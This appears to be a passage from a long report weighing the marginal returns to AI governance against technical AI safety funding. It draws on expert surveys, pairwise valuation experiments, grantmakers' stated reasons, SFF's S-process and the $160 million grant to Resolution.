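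ML4Good and MATS could run such a study. ML4Good offers a technical track and a governance and strategy track in the same eight-day bootcamps, so the length and setting are equal. MATS handled about 2,200 applications in its summer 2026 round through one central process, with tracks that included policy and strategy, technical governance and empirical research. Mentors ranked their applicants at the last stage, so a researcher could compare each mentor's lowest-ranked applicants who got offers with the highest-ranked on that mentor's waiting list.

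The organisers would define success before seeing any results, for example as full-time work in either field 18 months later, so that someone who switched fields would still count. A researcher would check applicants' careers without knowing who had taken part. Employers would say whether they had another equally good candidate, and the costs would include mentors' time. If the study found a cost of $200,000 per additional technical researcher and $100,000 per additional governance worker, as in the invented example, the governance track would be better value unless the funder thought a technical researcher was worth more than twice as much.

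## Surveys of researchers and practitioners

To choose between a governance training programme and a technical one, a funder needs a measure of their relative value, such as how many governance workers one technical researcher is worth. One way to estimate this is to ask people who know the work. Since 2022, a few surveys and experiments have measured something close to it, but most surveys cover only one of the two fields.

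### What existential-risk leaders wanted more of in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) polled the attendees, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published. The response rate is unknown.

Respondents could pick up to three of 14 sub-fields as the most important to give significantly more resources. The four most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15% of the 58 people who answered (about nine people) picking it. If everyone had picked three at random, about 21% would have picked each sub-field.

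Of recent surveys, this one shows the clearest preference for governance, but the design of the question probably exaggerated it. Governance work appeared under at least four headings, so someone who slightly preferred it could use all three picks on it and have none left for technical research. "Resources" can also mean things other than money, and attendees broadly agreed in their memos for the event that AI safety is short of talent rather than funding. One respondent added that the right answer depends heavily on who is giving the money and how.

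In a second question, respondents rated whether the community should put more or less into various risks "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was +0.78 for takeover by people using AI, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship, and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI, the risk that most technical safety work addresses. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

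Treaties and regulation are also meant to prevent misaligned AI from taking over, so the −0.14 figure should not be read as a vote against technical work. Respondents may also have understood "margin" in two ways, as a commenter pointed out. Some may have assumed that the total could grow and voted for more of nearly everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that every increase needed a cut somewhere else.

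The same commenter thought that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and that popular memos on the event's reading list had promoted concern about human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the survey is good evidence of what one influential circle believed in early 2026.

An earlier poll, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, had a similar result. It covers 25 people at a meeting for leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. They rated from 1 to 7 how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Government and policy expertise was among the highest-rated skills, and respondents disagreed about it less than about most others. A wide range of technical skills scored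 lower. But the question was about the whole movement, which also works on global health and farm animals, so the high score for policy expertise may have little to do with AI.

### The value of policy work, counted in technical researchers

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024) is the most direct attempt at an exchange rate between governance and technical work. The blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, how many additional technical alignment researchers graduating from a programme like MATS various other goods were worth. He kept 50 of the 61 responses, excluding the others mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension question.

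Commenters quoted many of the median answers as ratios, from which one can work out these values:

| Good | Median value in technical researchers |
|---|---|
| A typical policy person | 0.7 |
| An AI journalist | 1.2 |
| A good video explainer | 2 |
| A technical AI academic | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| An extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| A big company's attitude to safety, 5 points better | 20 |
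| US AI policy, 5 points better | 65 |

A typical technical researcher was therefore worth about 1.4 typical policy people, so a policy person was worth about 0.7 technical researchers. These figures don't measure returns because they leave out recruiting costs. Governance recruiting has the higher return if an additional governance worker costs less than 70% as much to recruit as an additional technical researcher. With the invented costs of $100,000 and $200,000 from the fellowship example, $1 million would produce 7 units of value through governance recruiting and 5 through technical recruiting.

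However, the two kinds of people were not equally qualified. A commenter observed that most technical researchers have around five years of research and work experience, while the survey's typical policy person was far less qualified and its extraordinary one far more. The commenter would have traded more than ten of the typical policy people for one who had worked in government long enough to know how it works, even without special connections. At the survey's median value, that person would be worth at least seven technical researchers. Whether a policy person is worth more than a technical researcher therefore depends on how qualified the policy person is assumed to be.

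The policy item is even harder to interpret. "Five points better" meant that the range of possible US policies would be centred on the respondent's 55th-percentile outcome instead of the 50th. The value of this shift depends on how much the respondent thinks policies differ. Someone who expects nearly all plausible policies to have similar results would place little value on it, and one commenter said this was roughly their position.

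At the median exchange rate, the shift was worth $8.1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker. Another commenter, who admitted to being biased, found this far too low for a government that can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Someone who mostly agreed suggested that $8 million might still buy an improvement of that size, since the best AI think tanks were asking for $2–5 million and seemed influential. This defence is about the cost of policy change rather than its value, so it and the objection could both be right. In that case, funding those think tanks would be worth much more than it costs.

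Alexander recommended using the results only as "a very rough starting point". That seems fair for the dollar values, since the median of $125,000 per researcher came from a wide range of estimates. The ratios between goods may be a little more reliable. A commenter who analysed the answers found that respondents who favoured policy work also tended to favour think tanks, and that those who favoured one kind of technical work tended to favour others. Random answers would not produce this pattern, which suggests that respondents applied general views about each field across the questions.

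### Comparing research works in pairs

People may find it easier to compare two things than to put a value on one. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) gives the example of asking specialists how much more valuable Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* is than a book on intelligent design. With enough such comparisons, an analyst can place every work on one scale.

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers he held in high regard to compare the value of 15 works, which ranged from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's paper founding information theory. Each researcher spent an hour or two on the task. An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs so that nobody could give a circular ranking, such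 as A above B, B above C and C above A.

To turn the answers into values, Sempere gave one reference paper a value of 1 and multiplied the ratios along each chain of comparisons linking another work to it. If three chains give a work values of 60, 20 and 25 times that of the reference paper, their geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is about 31. If the answers were perfectly consistent, all three chains would give the same number.

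The answers were very inconsistent. The researcher Misha Yagudin rated one work twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These ratings imply that the first is worth 400 times as much as the fourth, but he said 33 when the app showed him that pair. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent and generally was, but two ways of calculating the ratio between one pair of works from his answers gave 10 and 50,000.

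Disagreement between the researchers was larger. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable work to be worth about 126,000 times the least valuable, while Leech put the ratio at about 4 trillion. These ratios equal 5.1 and 12.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the average for the six researchers was 7.6. In the comments, Leech defended a gap on this scale by arguing that a short wiki entry has 100,000 times fewer readers than an influential book, covers a subject 1,000 times less important, and makes 1,000 times fewer new points, which comes to 11 orders of magnitude.

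They agreed much better on the order of the works than on the ratios, but a funder comparing costs needs the ratios. Knowing that a $1 million technical project is more valuable than a $400,000 governance project doesn't help unless the funder also knows whether it is more than 2.5 times as valuable. Yagudin's two answers differ by a factor of 12, and an error of that size could easily reverse a funding decision.

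The task partly explains this. The participants had little time, some were unsure what "value" meant, and few funders ever have to compare Shannon's work with a forum comment. Linchuan Zhang, another participant, said he had little intuition for the value of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the impact depends on a few specific events, such as a funder changing a decision after reading it. More time and a better app would not solve that problem. It applies at least as much to policy papers, because their readers in government rarely report what changed their minds.

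### Governance and technical grants in one experiment

Sempere's second experiment is much closer to what a funder needs because it used real grants. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to value nine of those grants. Two were clearly for governance: $429,770 for research on the global politics of AI by the Oxford group that became GovAI, and $400,000 for a series of AI policy seminars at the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington. Most of the others supported technical research or the people doing it. At least four of the six researchers had also taken part in the first experiment.

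The participants estimated the grants' counterfactual value in hindsight, giving ranges instead of single numbers. They first used the pairwise app. They then compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and each reference grant with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The two methods should have given similar answers, but the same person's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. For the Oxford grant, this happened to two of the five people who used both methods.

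After seeing both sets of answers, each person gave a best guess. One person attributed 71% of the nine grants' total value to the Oxford grant, 3.3 times as much as to the next best, although it had received only about a tenth of the money. The group then discussed the grants for an hour and again divided roughly 100 units of value among them. For the Oxford grant, the narrowest of the six final ranges was 48 to 90 units and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. Another was −16 to 54.

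Sempere called the final estimates fairly concordant because all six ranges overlap. But overlap shows little agreement when one person's range spans four orders of magnitude and another's includes the possibility that the grant did harm. Sempere counted convergence as only a weak sign of accuracy, acknowledged that social pressure may have caused it, and suggested that a separate group repeat the exercise.

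The experiment suggests that a small group of well-informed people thought one governance grant had done unusually well for its cost. It can't support a general claim about governance, because the result rests on one grant out of two. The participants also knew how GovAI had turned out. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, had since taken a senior strategy job at DeepMind, which Sempere considered a promising sign. A funder in 2018 would not have had that information, and a funder choosing among new policy groups today doesn't know how those groups will turn out.

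For important decisions, Sempere recommended spelling out how a grant would lower risk. He made a quick estimate for GovAI, using a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He assumed that GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. He reported a reduction in existential risk of about 0.08 percentage points, but his inputs multiply to about 0.16. Readers can find this mistake because he wrote down the steps, which is an advantage over giving only a ratio. The most influential input, the five-point improvement, is still a judgement, and Sempere thought a better estimate could be anywhere from below half a point to above five.

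The experiment took 20 to 40 person-hours, or three to five per grant. Repeating it with larger and more varied groups would cost very little for a funder that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Surveys that cover one side

Most of the larger surveys did not include a question comparing AI governance with technical safety. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) and *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) cover governance. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed technical researchers and, separately, effective altruists. The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published machine-learning papers, and the organisers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum asked experts from both fields about the needs of AI safety as a whole.

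| Survey | Date | Replies | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MichaelA and MaxRa | October–November 2022 | 107 of 229 (47%) | Funding for each of 53 governance goals |
| Schuett and colleagues | Published May 2023 | 51 of 92 (55%) | 50 safety practices for AI companies |
| Meta Coordination Forum | 2023 | 19 of 54 (35%) | The talent and infrastructure AI safety needs |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 (about 15%) | Future AI progress, and the priority of safety research |
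| AE Studio | 2024 | About 125 researchers and 250 effective altruists, from open invitations | How promising various research directions and causes are |

Ratings like these let respondents endorse every option without choosing between them. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed, on average, with all 50 proposed practices, but a company with a limited safety budget would still need to know which five to adopt first. About 70% of the machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought society should give safety research more priority than it does now, but nobody asked them whether the money for it should come from governance or from somewhere else.

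The survey by MichaelA and MaxRa is more useful for choosing among governance projects, since its respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each goal. Open Philanthropy commissioned it because the field was unsure what to aim for. A critic argued that finding good intermediate goals takes careful reasoning back from the final goal, which polling people can't replace. That objection is reasonable if the respondents haven't done this reasoning, but if some have, a survey is an easy way to find them.

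AE Studio found that alignment researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. They generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrives. This could be a reason to give technical research more money if more work would close the gap, or less if the problem is too hard to solve in time. Roughly two thirds also seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, a policy goal, though they may still doubt that donations would help achieve it.

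Pessimism about governance is just as hard to use when comparing returns. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. A donor might conclude that governance badly needs money, or that it is hopeless. Deciding between the two would require the experts' estimates of how much better institutions would do with another $100 million.

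AE Studio also asked people to predict what others in their community thought. Effective altruists expected their peers to rate AI risk among the most promising causes, but their peers rated it lower than global health and animal welfare. The predictions were closer to the largest funders' spending than to what people believed. Respondents may have inferred the community's opinion from its grants. If so, funders who ask what the field thinks could get answers that reflect their own past decisions.

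The alignment researchers accurately predicted their colleagues' favourite research directions, so this mistake is not universal. But participants in both groups had volunteered after seeing a forum post. A critic suspected that the sample was more junior than the word "researcher" implies. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year.

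### Do people favour their own field?

Respondents probably favor their own field, since people tend to choose work that they think is important. A survey's result could therefore depend on who was invited to take it. If everyone in McAleese's headcount voted for their own field, technical safety would win with 55% of the vote only because more people work in it, and the vote would contain no information about returns.

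The little direct evidence available suggests otherwise. Alexander compared respondents with policy experience to those with technical experience and found that their answers did not differ "enough to be interesting". All the respondents read the same blog, and with only 50 of them he could have missed a moderate difference, but a strong bias should have been visible. In the first pairwise experiment, Zhang rated one of his own posts much higher than the others did, but his rating of another of his pieces was towards the low end of the group's.

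Respondents' shared background may be a bigger problem than their loyalty to a field. Apart from the surveys of machine-learning authors and foreign policy experts, nearly all of these surveys recruited through effective altruism or the circles around it. Their respondents read the same forums, know each other and often depend on the same funders, so agreement among 60 of them is much less informative than agreement among 60 people who reached their views independently. The surveys mostly lack former legislative staff, regulators and company engineers, who see firsthand whether a policy brief or a safety method gets used.

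### What the average answer leaves out

Even an unbiased expert can answer a different question from the funder's. Alexander asked for the value of a typical graduate of a programme like MATS, "at the center, not the margin". A commenter noted that his rounded figure of $100,000 per graduate was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which makes expansion look like an excellent buy. Another objected that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the typical one, and that other people have already paid for much of the training applicants arrive with. The first commenter, speaking for MATS, replied that mentors choose by different criteria, so applicants don't have a single ranking from best to worst. Both were trying to infer a marginal return from an average one, and the survey answers couldn't show who was right.

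Averages also hide wide disagreement. The leaders Rethink Priorities surveyed in 2024 wanted, on average, 26.8% of effective altruism's money to go to AI safety, but individual answers ranged from about 5% to about 45%. Their estimates of what a new hire was worth typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude, though some of that spread reflects real differences between organisations. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several said they might have answered differently with more time.

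When experts give their estimates as ratios, the choice of average can decide the result. Suppose five experts think the next governance dollar does ten times as much good as the next technical dollar, and five think it does a tenth as much. The mean of their governance-to-technical ratios is 5.05, so governance looks about five times better. But if the same experts state their views as technical-to-governance ratios, the mean is again 5.05, and technical work looks about five times better. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, which implies that the fields are equally good, though none of the ten experts believes that.

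The geometric mean also fails when an answer is negative. Sempere ran into this in his second experiment, when some participants thought that a grant might have done harm and their answers "wrought havoc" with his calculations. Dropping the negative answers would have been easy, but it would overstate the returns to whichever field does harm more often.

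## Funders' decisions and stated reasons

Grants ought to be better evidence of a funder's beliefs than survey answers are of a respondent's. A funder that commits $160 million to one organisation can't spend it on another, whereas survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong.

It is hard to infer a funder's beliefs from its grants. Suppose a funder moves money between governance and technical work until no further move would help. By its own estimate, the next dollar would then do equally well in either field, whether the budget is split 50–50 or 90–10. A lopsided split suggests that the funder thinks one field can absorb more money before its returns fall, but not that the next dollar would do more good there. The reasons funders publish are therefore at least as informative as the amounts they give.

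### Why Coefficient Giving is spending more

Coefficient Giving stated two main reasons for its expansion in September 2026. It thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and cites rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents and AI companies' revenue growth. It also wants organisations to be ready for the expected wave of new donations. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers money they receive now more valuable than money they receive in two years.

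Both are reasons to spend sooner, and neither favours one field over the other. Coefficient Giving came closest to comparing returns in October 2025, when it admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI was raising the returns to technical safety work. Newer models give researchers useful tools, such as tools for verifying software, and AI progress has drawn more qualified people into safety research. This helps explain why its technical grants more than tripled in 2025. But it also wrote that AI progress had increased the political appetite for advocacy. It thought opportunities were improving in both fields but didn't say where the next dollar would do more.

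Coefficient Giving's decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator, and the institute for mathematicians got its $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Deciding quickly makes sense if time is short, but a 12-day decision probably doesn't include a careful comparison with what the money could do in the other field.

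### The claim that outside donors can do two to five times better

In the same October 2025 article, Coefficient Giving wrote that it can typically recommend AI safety grants to outside donors that it believes are 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal grant of its main funding partner, Good Ventures. It published no calculation. It did give four reasons:

- Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities, such as certain conservative groups that work on AI policy.
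- Many grantees, especially in policy, need a wider range of donors.
- Other funders can notice what Coefficient Giving misses. AISTOF, for example, was already funding technical work before Coefficient Giving scaled up.
- The whole field is short of money. Philanthropists spend about 20 times as much on climate change.

A shortage of money across the whole field can't explain the ratio, because it would also make Good Ventures' own next grant unusually good. An outside donor would then have no advantage over Good Ventures.

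Grantees' need for more donors could explain the whole range of 2–5, even if those grantees are only 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant. When a grantee limits how much it takes from one source, an outside dollar can let Good Ventures give it about one dollar more. Suppose a dollar to such a grantee does *k* times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. Together the two dollars do 2*k*, but Good Ventures has one dollar less for its marginal grant, so the net effect is 2*k* − 1. If *k* is 1, the donor gains nothing from the match. The outside dollar is worth 2 if *k* is 1.5 and 5 if *k* is 3.

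Coefficient Giving doesn't give separate ratios for governance and technical work. Its reasons apply more to governance, since the ones about conservative policy groups and the need for suitable donors mostly concern policy, but its AISTOF example is technical. The ratio mostly reflects one foundation's constraints. A conservative think tank may be an excellent choice for a new donor because Good Ventures won't fund it, even if policy research as a whole is no better than technical research.

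Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had described similar gaps in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (2025). These included many think tanks outside the US that don't want to seem influenced by an American organisation. On the technical side, he thought Good Ventures was probably giving too little to nonprofits such as FAR AI. He guessed that groups in the gaps had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to win money in a recent SFF round. His estimate overlaps with the lower part of Coefficient Giving's range, but both are guesses about the same funder, so the overlap is weak evidence for either.

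The 2–5 figure is also more than a year old, and Coefficient Giving's AI spending has roughly tripled since then. The advantage for outsiders may have grown because Coefficient Giving has had to accept weaker grants to spend that much, or shrunk because new funders have already paid for the best neglected groups.

### The $160 million for Resolution

Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, combines Timaeus with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was the institute's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called its award to Resolution "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving says it wants to bet big from the start where it has high conviction. Its published explanation is brief, and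 most of the public reasoning comes from Resolution.

AI companies mostly test their models and fix the problems they find. Resolution thinks this approach can't give anyone much confidence, before a superintelligent system exists, that the system will behave well in situations nobody could test. It wants principled reasons for such confidence, such as an *asymptotic guarantee*, which is a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely given enough training time and data. Resolution doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, so it plans to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then use experiments to bring actual training closer to those assumptions.

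Much of the money is for automation. Coding agents can now run experiments, and AI models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics. Resolution argues that theory makes it safer to rely on these systems, because a proof filters out false progress that an experiment might miss. Automation takes large amounts of computing, and Resolution also pays well above nonprofit salaries. It prefers one large organisation to several small ones, partly because AI companies may demand expensive security before they share their best models, and partly because researchers in one building exchange ideas more often than researchers in separate groups.

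Resolution acknowledges that it knows of no single line of research that is highly likely to succeed, that it isn't confident automation will work in time, and that it may take scarce senior researchers from other groups. The grant's terms allow for some of these risks. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

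The $160 million commitment is larger than everything Coefficient Giving's technical team gave in 2025. Its size partly reflects the cost of computing and senior researchers, so it does not necessarily show that the funder favours technical work. Few policy groups could spend that much. CSET, one of the largest, has received a little over $100 million in its whole history.

The research could also help through governance. Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because it may find only obstacles, and an independent group can publicise those more freely. Convincing evidence that alignment is very hard might advance regulation more than a policy paper would.

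### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a method that comes much closer to measuring marginal returns. Its *S-process* asks evaluators how the value of each grant changes as the grant gets larger:

1. Organisations apply. Most first receive a quick "speculation grant" from one of about 40 people with small budgets, which guarantees them a place in the next round.
2. Each evaluator reads applications and draws a curve for each one, showing how much good another dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. The curves usually slope downwards.
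3. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much the funder values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. An algorithm hands out the money in small slices. Each slice goes to the evaluator whom the funder currently values most, and then to the applicant that this evaluator currently values most. Both then move down their curves, and the algorithm repeats the step.
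6. The funders look at the result and make the final decision.

An applicant doesn't need broad agreement, since one enthusiastic evaluator with enough weight can secure a grant.

In an invented example, an evaluator thinks the first dollar to a policy group is worth 10 units, and that the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $1 million. She thinks the first dollar to a technical laboratory is worth only 6 units, but that the value of additional dollars doesn't reach zero until $3 million.

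| Budget | Policy group | Laboratory | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | 6 units |
| $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | 5 units |
| $2.5 million | $750,000 | $1.75 million | 2.5 units |

The policy group's share falls from 100% to 30% even though the evaluator never changes her mind. The same could happen to a real funder whose budget grows quickly, so part of Coefficient Giving's shift towards technical work might come from having more money to place rather than from a new view of the two fields.

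#### What the 2026 round shows

SFF split its main 2026 round into three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness, with twelve evaluators between them. Manifund reports these results:

| Part of the round | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $31.22 million |
| Main Track | $13.49 million |
| Fairness Track | $8.02 million |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | $10.40 million |
| Total | $63.13 million |

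The last part, judging by its name, is an artificial evaluator that averages the real ones. SFF had expected $14–28 million for the whole round and $2–4 million for the Freedom Track. The Freedom Track received about half of the money, nearly eight times its top estimate.

Several explanations fit the totals. Freedom Track evaluators may have drawn higher or flatter curves than the others, or the funders may have trusted them more. The round also had a second funder for the first time, and Moskovitz may have valued different evaluators than Tallinn did. The totals are of little use for comparing governance with technical work, because the tracks don't follow that division.

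The algorithm also didn't settle every grant decision. The chief executive of the company that runs the process said it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications they recommended did not go forward. The company now asks a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. It also doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. That rule is much more likely to affect a campaign group than a laboratory, regardless of the evaluators' curves.

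#### What the curves could show

SFF publishes the amounts it recommends but not the curves, which may be the best existing data on the question funders face. An evaluator who judged both a policy group and a laboratory had to put them on the same scale. Dividing one curve's value by the other's, at the amounts the two applicants finally received, would give that evaluator's estimate of their relative marginal return. Twelve evaluators could each supply such estimates for many pairs of applicants.

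Evaluators may use different scales, so one person's 10 may be another's 3, but their ratios can be compared. Some ratios would be close to 1 because the algorithm keeps giving money to an evaluator's best remaining option until it stops being the best. The more informative ratios would come from applicants who received more or less than a particular evaluator wanted. SFF could remove the names and label each applicant as governance, technical or mixed before releasing the data.

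Lightcone Commons, whose staff worked on the S-process, runs a similar system and has made its first round of funding decisions. It helps funders who want to support the same project split the cost, and lets them join without committing money in advance. It has fifteen evaluators and plans monthly rounds, so it could soon have more data of this kind than SFF.

### The case for advocacy

Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected work in AI safety. His report covers 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations. His top recommendations on existential risk are to talk to policymakers about it and to write legislation. His other two top recommendations are about AI's effects on animals.

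He argues that technical and policy research lower risk only if governments or companies adopt the results, and that few people work on getting them adopted. AI companies already pay for safety research, but he thinks they use their policy budgets mostly to oppose regulation. He also prefers advocacy to policy research, and cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. His argument therefore doesn't support simply moving money from technical work to governance, because much of it would pay for more policy research.

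The evidence behind the ranking is thin. Rethink Priorities, which prepared the summary, used "quick estimates" to put funding for implementation at less than 10% of funding for research. Dickens wrote that he had made no serious attempt to estimate the balance between research and advocacy. He had three months and no background in policy. He also set technical research aside before he looked for projects, partly because others know more about it, so he did not choose advocacy by comparing all 34 areas. He had reached much the same conclusion about a year earlier in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), where he wrote that alignment research might well fail to solve the problem before superintelligent AI arrives, and that policy work seemed more promising.

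Dickens responds to the objection that strong regulation is politically impossible by arguing that alignment is also nowhere near solved, that the public favours regulation, and that SB 1047 failed only because of a veto. He thought there was a good chance of a friendlier Congress after the 2026 elections, and the results support him.

He gives more weight to the worry that advocacy backfires. His earlier research found that peaceful protests increased public support, and he infers that milder kinds of advocacy are unlikely to do harm. He admits that he has no direct evidence for this inference, and that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default. The inference seems shaky when applied to lobbying, because protests are mainly meant to change public opinion, while a lobbying campaign can provoke a rich industry to organise against it. On the objection that American rules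 might help less careful developers elsewhere, he says only that international cooperation could avoid the problem.

#### Lobbying groups instead of charities

Some donors make a narrower case for giving to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups instead of research charities. They argue that companies can ignore a safety method that slows them down until a law requires it, and that large foundations rarely pay for lobbying. As evidence, one advocate searched a list of 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 for the word "policy" and counted only three policy grants. A reader pointed out that this count missed at least five grants of over $1 million, including ones to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security.

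Another reader objected that many charities also do advocacy and are short of money, so a group's tax status is a poor guide to whether it needs a donation. A third reported having five or six years of lobbying experience and good government contacts in Britain but finding almost no AI safety jobs to apply for. If many people are in this position, advocacy groups could hire more qualified staff if they had the money, whereas technical research has money but too few people to hire, and the next dollar would do more in advocacy. This is one person's experience, but a funder could cheaply check how common it is by advertising a few such jobs.

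#### Where the two sides disagree

Dickens and Resolution both think superintelligent AI may arrive soon, but they draw opposite conclusions. Dickens thinks research works best over long periods that probably won't be available, while Resolution thinks AI agents can fit much more research into the remaining time. They disagree largely about whether automated alignment research will work soon enough, and Resolution isn't sure it will.

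Resolution and Dickens disagree less than they seem to about whether companies will adopt the research. Resolution concedes that no theory-focused nonprofit has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models, but it hopes to do so through its scale and collaboration with the companies. Dickens would presumably reply that a company can still decline to use the results.

Other governance funders pick a particular gap to fill and don't rank the fields. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals run with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for work on countries other than the US and China. Such countries control parts of the chip supply chain and could act as neutral inspectors of an international agreement. These are good reasons to think the work could help, but they don't show whether $10 million of it is worth more than $10 million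 of interpretability research.

### What happens if AI companies crash?

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) for a strategy summit in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. Its first question is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher.

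The question matters to funders because much of their money depends on AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked $40 billion a year of potential giving to two stock market listings. A twentieth of that, $2 billion, would exceed all that AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Anthropic has since gone public, but a donor whose wealth is in its shares could still lose most of it. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI.

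A crash would probably hurt expensive plans more than cheap ones. Resolution originally hoped to raise $100–150 million, and at least ten times as much if its early work succeeds. A laboratory that needs more than $1 billion depends on the boom continuing, while a policy group that needs $3 million a year could survive on a few donors who own no AI shares. A funder who thinks a crash is likely therefore has some reason to prefer cheaper organisations, or to pay the expensive ones several years in advance.

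One commenter thought a crash might not matter much, because money would be worth far less in a world where AI had slowed down. If so, donors have the most money when they most need it, so they have less reason to protect against a crash. Chen added that a government might shut down one company in favour of a rival, in which case the donors could lose their money while the danger stayed the same.

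### Why a grant may not reflect a belief about returns

A funder with a firm view of the two fields may still be unable to act on it, most commonly because of a shortage of staff. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each has to place an average of $17–33 million annually.

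People under that pressure have a good reason to prefer large grants. Suppose a grantmaker has six weeks, enough to investigate either a $2 million policy grant that does 3 units of good per million dollars or a $50 million laboratory grant that does 1 unit per million. The policy grant does three times as much good per dollar, but the laboratory grant does 50 units of good in total and the policy grant only 6. If the money would otherwise sit unspent, choosing the laboratory grant is correct. An outsider who sees only the grants would wrongly conclude that the funder thinks technical work does more good per dollar.

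Staff shortages have also held back technical grants. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote before the recent expansion that his team had too few grantmakers and had trouble hiring technical ones. He also wrote that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. So its low technical spending in those years didn't mean that it thought technical work had low returns, and some of the growth since then probably comes from hiring. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that his governance team had closed a call for proposals so that its staff could recruit people for gaps that no good applicant had offered to fill, which takes far more staff time per dollar.

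American foundations can't legally contribute to political campaigns, so we can't infer their views on campaign funding from its absence in their grant lists. Individual donors can contribute, so a person who runs a foundation and also gives to campaigns may look like a technical funder in the foundation's grant records and a governance funder in campaign finance records.

#### Reputation and money

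Policy grants can embarrass a funder in ways that technical grants seldom do. Some funders worry that supporting partisan groups would make AI safety a partisan cause. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that this fear is misplaced when the public already supports a policy. One of its examples is that President Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because they were unpopular. Such examples show that criticism can work against an unpopular policy, but not whether a popular cause keeps its support in both parties once one of them adopts it. Cautious funders fear losing that bipartisan support. If garrison is right, some funders have been turning down good governance grants because of a misplaced fear.

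Donors also have financial ties to the industry. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, contends that the effective altruism movement, which is behind much of this funding, has grown too close to AI companies. Coefficient Giving gives away its shares in AI companies so that its policy funding stays independent of them.

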